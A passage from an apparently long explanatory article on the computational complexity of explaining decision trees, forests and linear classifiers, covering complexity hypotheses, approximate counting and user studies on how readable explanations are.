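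In a large formula, no single value of T separates all the clauses, and computing the slopes takes a long time, so the saving over trying every setting is tiny. Dias and Lima calculate that the general bound beats 2ⁿ only for n above about 10³² if the constant hidden in the O is 2, and only above about 10¹²⁶ if it is 3. When they extracted the constants from OpenAI's sharpest proof, which covers formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, they found no guaranteed saving until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion digits in binary.

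Szeider calculated that the algorithm behind OpenAI's best bound simply tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Refinements may lower the threshold, but *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of that type would help with general formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

### Is "exponentially" still right?

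Whether explaining a forest takes exponential time now depends on how one measures the forest's size. If a voting forest has L leaves in total, a circuit can follow the paths and add up the votes using a number of gates proportional to L. A standard translation turns the circuit into a three-literal formula of proportional size with the same number of solutions. The new algorithms can therefore check a sufficient reason, or compute a completion share, in 2^(O(L/√(log L))) time, which is subexponential in L.

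The same saving applies to many problems that don't involve forests. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) proves that if a machine can verify a proposed solution to a problem in t steps, an algorithm can solve the problem in 2^(O(t/√(log t))) time.

The running time may still be almost exponential. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. Under this hypothesis, satisfiability for formulas of length ℓ can't be solved in 2^(ℓ^(1−ε)) time for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because √(log ℓ) grows more slowly than any fixed power of ℓ.

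Brunner and colleagues also prove that a reduction carries this bound over to another problem if it enlarges the instance by at most a constant factor. The tautology reduction meets this condition because it turns m three-literal terms into m trees with four leaves each and m − 1 constant trees, for a total of 5m − 1 leaves. So if the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds, no algorithm can check a sufficient reason in 2^(L^0.99) time, where L is the number of leaves, even when each tree has at most three tests.

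The results change again if we count features instead of leaves and allow large trees. The clique construction from the section on using fewer trees shows why. Suppose a graph has ten groups of 1,024 nodes each. Each group has ten yes-or-no features that select one of its nodes, so the ensemble has 100 features. Each of the 45 pairs of groups has a tree that uses 20 features and has about a million leaves. In general, k groups of N nodes require k log₂ N features.

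Now suppose an algorithm could check a sufficient reason for a forest with F features in

2^(F/h(F))

time, multiplied by a fixed power of the forest's size, where h grows without limit. Once the graph is large enough for h(F) to reach k, the first factor is at most 2^(F/k) = N. For smaller graphs, N is bounded in terms of k alone. Either way, the algorithm would find cliques in fixed-parameter tractable time, provided that a program can compute how large F must be for h(F) to reach k. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses this argument to replace many lower bounds that depended on ETH.

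Explaining forests with large trees could plausibly still take time exponential in the number of features. This relies on the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1], which is stronger than P ≠ NP.

### Must the exponent grow with the number of trees?

ETH was an important reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1], but its failure doesn't imply that every W[1] problem is in FPT. Molter explains that a version of ETH is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1], where M[1] is a class contained in W[1]. The new algorithms show that M[1] equals FPT, but W[1] may still be larger.

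An attempt to find cliques with the new algorithms fails because they require clauses of fixed length. A formula can describe k nodes with only k log₂ N variables, but the clause that rules out a particular pair of nodes needs about 2 log₂ N literals. Splitting the long clauses into short ones adds new variables for each clause, and there may be about k²N² clauses, so the formula then has too many variables for the algorithms to help.

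Szeider has proposed a new hypothesis to fill the gap. It concerns the problem of finding a clique with one node from each row of a graph whose nodes are arranged in a k × k grid. Trying all kᵏ choices takes 2^(O(k log k)) time, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm is fundamentally faster. Molter notes that it implies FPT ≠ W[1]. It also implies that the exponent for finding cliques of size k in ordinary graphs grows in proportion to k. A faster clique algorithm from 2026 doesn't contradict the hypothesis because, as Brunner and colleagues explain, the algorithm only improves the constant in the exponent.

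FPT ≠ W[1] alone implies a much weaker lower bound on the exponent. It would allow a running time of n^(log k), for example. Under Szeider's hypothesis, the exponent for a forest of t trees must be at least proportional to √t, because the clique construction uses about k² trees for k groups. The best general method described earlier, which searches half of the trees, has an exponent of about t/2.

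The earlier bound for linear classifiers with short weights has also lost its basis. It said that the exponent must be roughly proportional to the number of classifiers, and it came from results on integer programs that assume ETH. A weaker bound follows from FPT ≠ W[1]. Number the nodes in each of k groups from 1 to N, and create a feature for each node and each edge between groups. Then require that

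- exactly one node is switched on in each group;
- exactly one edge is switched on between each pair of groups;
- the number of each selected node matches the number at the corresponding end of each selected edge.

For three groups, these are 3 + 3 + 6 = 12 linear equations, with weights no larger than N. They have a solution exactly when the graph contains a triangle with one node in each group. The earlier construction turns d equations into 4d − 1 voting classifiers, so 12 equations become 47 classifiers. At the input where every feature is 0, the ensemble outputs 0, and the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when the graph has no such triangle. The number of classifiers depends only on the number of groups, so the exponent has to grow with the number of classifiers unless FPT = W[1].

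If FPT and W[1] were equal, checking a sufficient reason would be fixed-parameter tractable in the number of trees, but it might still be too slow for ten trees. Computing completion shares might remain harder, because the equality isn't known to extend to the counting version of W[1].

### P versus NP is still open

The refutation of ETH doesn't affect NP-hardness results. ETH would have implied P ≠ NP, but its failure doesn't imply P = NP, since the new running time is far above every polynomial. Science Official reported that Leslie Goldberg of the University of Oxford cautioned against viewing the result as progress on P versus NP.

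GeekRadar's *AI agents are tackling P versus NP* (2026) reported on 29 November that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for resolving P versus NP, still listed it as unsolved. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. It quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in November that he now feels a proof "is not far".

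In 1979, Leslie Valiant posed an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question for circuits that only add and multiply. It asks whether two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, are equal. Roughly, VP contains the polynomials that such circuits can compute with polynomially many operations, and VNP contains sums of exponentially many terms that are each easy to compute. The standard example in VNP is the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc, while the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. Small circuits can compute the determinant of a large table, but Valiant conjectured that none can compute the permanent.

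OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, less than four hours apart. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and comes with 73,000 lines of Lean, and that OpenAI's comes with 440,000. According to the summary of Anthropic's paper, P versus NP remains unresolved.

This result is closely related to the counting problems for ensembles. If every entry in a table is 0 or 1, the permanent counts the ways to match each row with a different column using only the 1s. Computing that number is #P-complete, as is computing a completion share. VP ≠ VNP means that no family of small circuits can compute the permanent for all possible entries using only addition and multiplication.

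An ordinary program has more freedom because it can also inspect the digits of a number and treat different inputs differently. For instance, it can use the determinant of a matrix of whole numbers to find only whether the permanent is odd, because the two differ only in the signs of their terms, and changing a sign never changes whether a sum is odd. Other shortcuts might exist, so VP ≠ VNP doesn't prove that counting is hard for ordinary computers. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) notes that a strengthened form of P ≠ NP implies VP ≠ VNP, but nobody has derived P ≠ NP from VP ≠ VNP.

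### What would follow from P = NP?

If P = NP, there is a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability. It could replace a SAT solver in checking sufficient reasons and finding the smallest contrastive reason.

Finding a minimum sufficient reason would take two steps. The algorithm for satisfiability would first give a polynomial-time program for checking whether a set of features is sufficient. Deciding whether any set of at most d features passes this check would then be in NP, so the same algorithm could do it. For these three questions, the differences in complexity class between trees, forests, linear classifiers and neural networks would disappear.

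Even if satisfiability could be solved in polynomial time, the explanations might still take too long to compute in practice. Suppose it took s³ steps for a formula of size s. With s = 1,000, checking whether one set of features is sufficient would take 10⁹ steps. A formula describing this check would have size about 10⁹, so finding the minimum sufficient reason could take 10²⁷ steps, or about 32 billion years at a billion steps per second.

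Nobody knows whether P = NP would make exact counting possible in polynomial time. A satisfiability algorithm determines whether a formula has a solution, but a formula can have exponentially many solutions to count. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time algorithm for exact counting would give one for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, which includes Σ₂ᵖ, but nobody has proved the converse.

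A fast algorithm for satisfiability would make approximate counting fast too, by a method that goes back to Larry Stockmeyer in 1983. A program adds random conditions that each cut the number of solutions roughly in half, and uses that algorithm to test whether any remain. The number of conditions needed to eliminate every solution gives a rough estimate of how many there were.

The three-tree ensemble from the first section accepts five inputs: 1100, 1101, 1110, 1111 and 0111. Requiring an even number of 1s leaves 1100 and 1111. Also requiring x₃ = 0 leaves only 1100, and then requiring x₁ = 0 leaves none. It took three conditions to eliminate every accepted input, which suggests that there are between about 4 and 8 of them.

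The program can improve the estimate by counting the combined solutions of several independent copies of the ensemble. With 140 copies, the three-tree ensemble would have 5¹⁴⁰ combined solutions. If the estimate of that number is off by a factor of 4, the estimate's 140th root is still within about 1 percent of 5. If P = NP, a deterministic polynomial-time procedure could also replace the random choices.

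Completion shares could therefore be approximated to within any chosen percentage, which sampling can't guarantee for very small shares.

Approximate counting works for Shapley values of the class only in some cases. With yes-or-no features and a uniform distribution, a program can count the combinations of an order and a random input in which revealing a feature changes the output from 0 to 1, then subtract the number in which it changes the output from 1 to 0. If these counts are 1,000,000 and 999,990, a 1 percent error in either is about 10,000, far more than the difference of 10. Approximate counting is enough if revealing the feature can never lower the output, because the second count is then 0.

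### Typical forests, single forests and real running times

The hardness proofs don't settle how hard it is to explain trained forests, and a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't change that. In 1995, Impagliazzo described a possible world, Heuristica, where P ≠ NP but NP problems are easy on typical inputs. None of the assumptions in the table rules this out for forests trained on real data. Ruling it out would require a theory of which forests training produces.

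The assumptions also don't make any one forest hard to explain. A hardness result concerns ensembles of unlimited size, while a program for a single forest can include facts about that forest. For example, the nine-row table of leaf combinations for the three-tree ensemble is enough to answer all five questions. A forest with 100 trees may have no table of practical size, but it may also compute something as simple as x₁, and complexity classes don't distinguish between these cases.

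The results also do not determine which of two programs is faster at a given size. An algorithm that takes 2^√n steps is not polynomial, but at n = 100 it takes 1,024 steps, while an n³-step algorithm takes a million. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin that if P = NP, almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice". Similarly, a proof of P = NP might come with an algorithm for finding explanations that is slower than today's solvers on every forest in use.

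## Does "easy to compute" mean "easy to understand"?

An explanation that is easy to compute is not always easy to understand. Computational interpretability ranks models by how much computation it takes to explain them. A person may still find the explanation too long, or may learn more by reading the model itself.

### The case for measuring computation

The main advantage of a computational definition of interpretability is precision. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) notes that researchers don't agree on how to define or measure interpretability. A computational definition turns a claim such as "trees are more interpretable than neural networks" into a theorem about a particular question.

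Many of these theorems also match common opinion, but this only weakly supports the measure, because common opinion could be wrong. Barceló and colleagues say they study how well a formal notion correlates with "folk wisdom".

A third argument is that an explanation is useless if nobody can compute it. That is true, but users care about the actual running time, not the worst case. Forests are hard to explain in the worst case, yet solvers usually explain a forest of 100 trees in under a second. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their approach, and call for parameters that better describe how hard a model is to explain in practice.

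### The ranking depends on the question

As the first section showed, linear classifiers rank above trees for minimum sufficient reasons but below them for counting completions, so the measure can't rank the two by overall interpretability. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open the challenge of finding a measure that doesn't depend on particular questions.

There may be no single measure of interpretability, because people want explanations for different purposes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that a regulator asking why a bank refused someone a loan may need a different explanation than a data scientist debugging the model. Ranking models separately for each question is still useful, as long as people who call a model "more interpretable" say which question they mean.

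For some questions, the ranking disappears. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* considers only explanations of single predictions, and *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to whole models. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) study a question about the whole model, namely which k features best determine its output on average. They draw a random input, then a second one that agrees with it on the chosen features, and measure how often the model gives both the same class.

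In the three-tree ensemble, feature 2 is the best single choice. If x₂ = 0, both outputs are 0. If x₂ = 1, each output is 1 with probability 5/8, so the two agree with probability 25/64 + 9/64 = 34/64. The average of 1 and 34/64 is 49/64, or about 77 percent.

The algorithm only needs to run the model on inputs it selects, so it works the same way for a tree, a forest or a network. If the features are independent, it finds a nearly optimal set with high probability. Its running time is fixed-parameter tractable in the size limit, the number of values per feature and the required accuracy. The corresponding question about a single prediction is hard even for one decision tree.

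### Explanations that are too long

A program can quickly find a subset-minimal sufficient reason for a tree, but the reason may contain dozens of features. Koriche and Bounia cite psychological research suggesting that people can handle only four or five interacting variables at once. The reasons described earlier, which a solver computed for boosted trees, had a median of eight features.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how the length and form of an explanation affect its readers. They recruited 900 people online and analyzed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take unusually long. Participants read if-then rules about the food or medicine that suited imaginary aliens, so they couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They then predicted a recommendation, checked one, or decided whether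 a change in the alien's situation would affect whether a recommendation was right. The rules had between 2 and 10 lines in the experiment on length. These are the estimated effects on the time people took to answer correctly:

| Change to the rules | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in each rule's output | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more newly defined concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
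| One more repetition of the conditions | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both versions, lines and terms in only one, and repetition in neither. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study that used only the checking task, found a similar pattern.

People also answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time instead of defining a name for it. Counting lines or features therefore misses part of what makes an explanation hard to read. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed.

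The type of question mattered more. In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed situation than to make predictions, and they got more of them wrong. A computer can answer such a question by evaluating the rules twice.

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) did find an effect on accuracy in a more recent experiment, reported in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*. They showed just under 100 people two explained examples each of a type of flower, mushroom and cactus, then had them classify six new examples of each without explanations. Some participants had seen full explanations. Others had seen versions that merged similar details, such as "water or mud", left out irrelevant ones, or did both.

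Merging details improved accuracy, with or without removal, but removal alone had no significant effect. Only the group that had both changes was significantly faster than the group with full explanations, although Saribatur and colleagues credit removal with making people faster. Confidence didn't differ significantly between groups. The evidence is modest, since the groups ranged from 15 to 44 people and the overall effect on accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049).

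Studies of the form of explanations give mixed results:

- In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people understood counterfactual explanations less well than explanations based on features. Contrastive reasons, the formal version of counterfactuals, are usually much shorter than sufficient reasons, so a short explanation isn't always a clear one.
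- *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared pictures, rules and ordinary language with no explanation at all. The title states the result.
- In a clinical study, *Fool Me Once?* (2024), the average time per case rose from 36.0 seconds without an explanation to 43.1 seconds with text and images combined. Whether the explanation was correct made no significant difference to the time people spent.

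None of these experiments tests whether people understand models better when their explanations are in a lower complexity class.

One way to keep explanations short is to fix the number of features, k, and have a program search for the k features that best preserve a prediction, even if they don't guarantee it. At the input 1111, the best single feature for the three-tree ensemble is x₂, which keeps the prediction on 5/8 of completions. But finding the best k features for one prediction is NP-hard even for a single decision tree, so limiting the length of an explanation can make it easier to read but harder to compute. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) suggest studying how the difficulty of finding an explanation relates to the explanation's complexity.

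### Explanations for realistic inputs

Sufficient reasons have to hold even for impossible inputs. Suppose a decision tree distinguishes images of the digits 0 and 1. A set of pixels is a sufficient reason for the answer "0" only if the tree still answers "0" when the other pixels show part of a cat.

Amir and colleagues therefore add a second model, a detector that accepts realistic inputs and rejects all others. A set of features is a sufficient reason if the prediction stays the same for every completion that the detector accepts. A contrastive reason must lead to an input that the detector accepts.

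This can make explanations shorter. Suppose the three-tree ensemble's inputs always have x₁ = 1 when x₂ = 1. The minimum sufficient reason at 1111 then shrinks from {1, 2} to {2}, because fixing x₂ = 1 also determines x₁. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring such constraints can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations. Here, {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4} are both subset-minimal without the constraint but redundant with it. Cooper and Amgoud remove such explanations by comparing which inputs each one covers.

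However, using a detector can make explanations much harder to compute. Amir and colleagues prove that explaining a model with a detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector. For example, suppose we want to know whether a set S is a sufficient reason for a network's output at x. We can instead ask whether S is a sufficient reason for a simple classifier that outputs 1 only on x, using a detector that accepts x and every input on which the network's output differs from its output at x. The two questions have the same answer, because any input other than x that matches x on S and is accepted by the detector is a counterexample for both.

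With a neural network as the detector, the complexity changes as follows:

| Question | Tree alone | Tree with detector | Linear classifier alone | Linear classifier with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest contrastive reason | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

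For a forest, these questions are in the same higher classes with or without the detector. So if a network determines which inputs are realistic, a single tree is no longer more interpretable than a forest on any of them.

A simpler detector may avoid this. If the model and the detector are both trees, a program can attach a copy of one to every leaf of the other and explain the combined tree. For an ensemble of k trees, a tree detector counts as one more tree, so listing the combinations of leaves still takes polynomial time for each fixed k.

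Amir and colleagues claim that the same is true of decision diagrams in which no path tests a feature twice, but this is false unless P = NP. In an AND of ORs, we can give every occurrence of a variable its own feature. One small diagram can then check that every clause is true, since the clauses no longer share features, and another can check that all copies of each variable are equal. If the first diagram is the model and the second is the detector, finding a realistic input with output 1 means finding an assignment that satisfies the formula.

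The subset-sum construction also works for linear classifiers. If the model outputs 1 when 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 7x₃ ≤ 7 and the detector accepts sums of at most 8, an accepted input that changes the prediction at 000 must have a sum of exactly 8. Finding the smallest contrastive reason is therefore NP-complete even when both models are linear.

Good detectors are also hard to build, as Amir and colleagues acknowledge, and in practice they only approximate the set of realistic inputs. If a detector wrongly rejects a counterexample, a set of features may look sufficient when it isn't.

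Later work has used simpler restrictions. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues use a dataset in place of the true distribution, so only its rows count as realistic inputs. A program can then check a sufficient reason for any model in one pass over the dataset, by looking for a row that agrees with x on the chosen features but gets a different class. Koriche and Bounia object that a dataset with many features covers only a negligible fraction of the possible inputs, so explanations based on it may miss how the model works.

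*FAME* (2026), a method for neural networks, requires an explanation to hold only for inputs close to x. In a tree ensemble, if "close" means that each feature stays within its own range, a program can ignore the leaves outside those ranges.

### Reading the model directly

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and others argue that people should use models they can read directly rather than explain a black box afterwards, especially for important decisions. Bassan and colleagues distinguish computational interpretability from this focus on human understanding. They also note that their results cover only certain kinds of explanations and base models.

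The hardness results have little bearing on models small enough to read. A tree with eight leaves tests at most seven features, so a program can answer all five questions by trying at most 128 inputs. But the results help show why a forest of readable trees isn't necessarily readable, since a reader would also have to keep track of how the trees' paths overlap.

A polynomial-time algorithm does not make a large model readable. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a decision tree learning the boundary y = x, and argues that a person learns as little from the resulting rules as from the weights of a neural network. If x and y are whole numbers from 1 to 100, a tree that tests x ≥ y by comparing one feature at a time with a constant needs at least 199 leaves. A linear classifier can express the same rule as x − y ≥ 0.

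Even a simple, visible model may not help people make better decisions. In four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions.

People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were best at predicting its output. But they didn't follow its predictions significantly more when that would have helped them. In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients were also less likely to correct the model's large errors on unusual apartments, such as ones with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This difference essentially disappeared in the fourth experiment when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, which suggests the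 coefficients had distracted people. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were worst at predicting the model's output, even though a linear model with eight features is trivial for a program to explain.

*Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can read the printed form of a trained model and answer questions about it, such as what it predicts for a certain input. GPT-4o, released in 2024, answered 69 percent of the questions correctly for linear regression, 66 percent for a tree with eight leaves and 17 percent for TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data. This agrees with the complexity results, which show that explanations are easier to compute for trees and linear models than for neural networks.

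The score depends on both what a model computes and how it is printed. Singh and colleagues had coding agents redesign models and their printed forms together. One new model scored 71 percent and predicted almost as accurately as TabPFN. These scores measure how well a language model can read a model's printed form, and people may find different forms easier to read.
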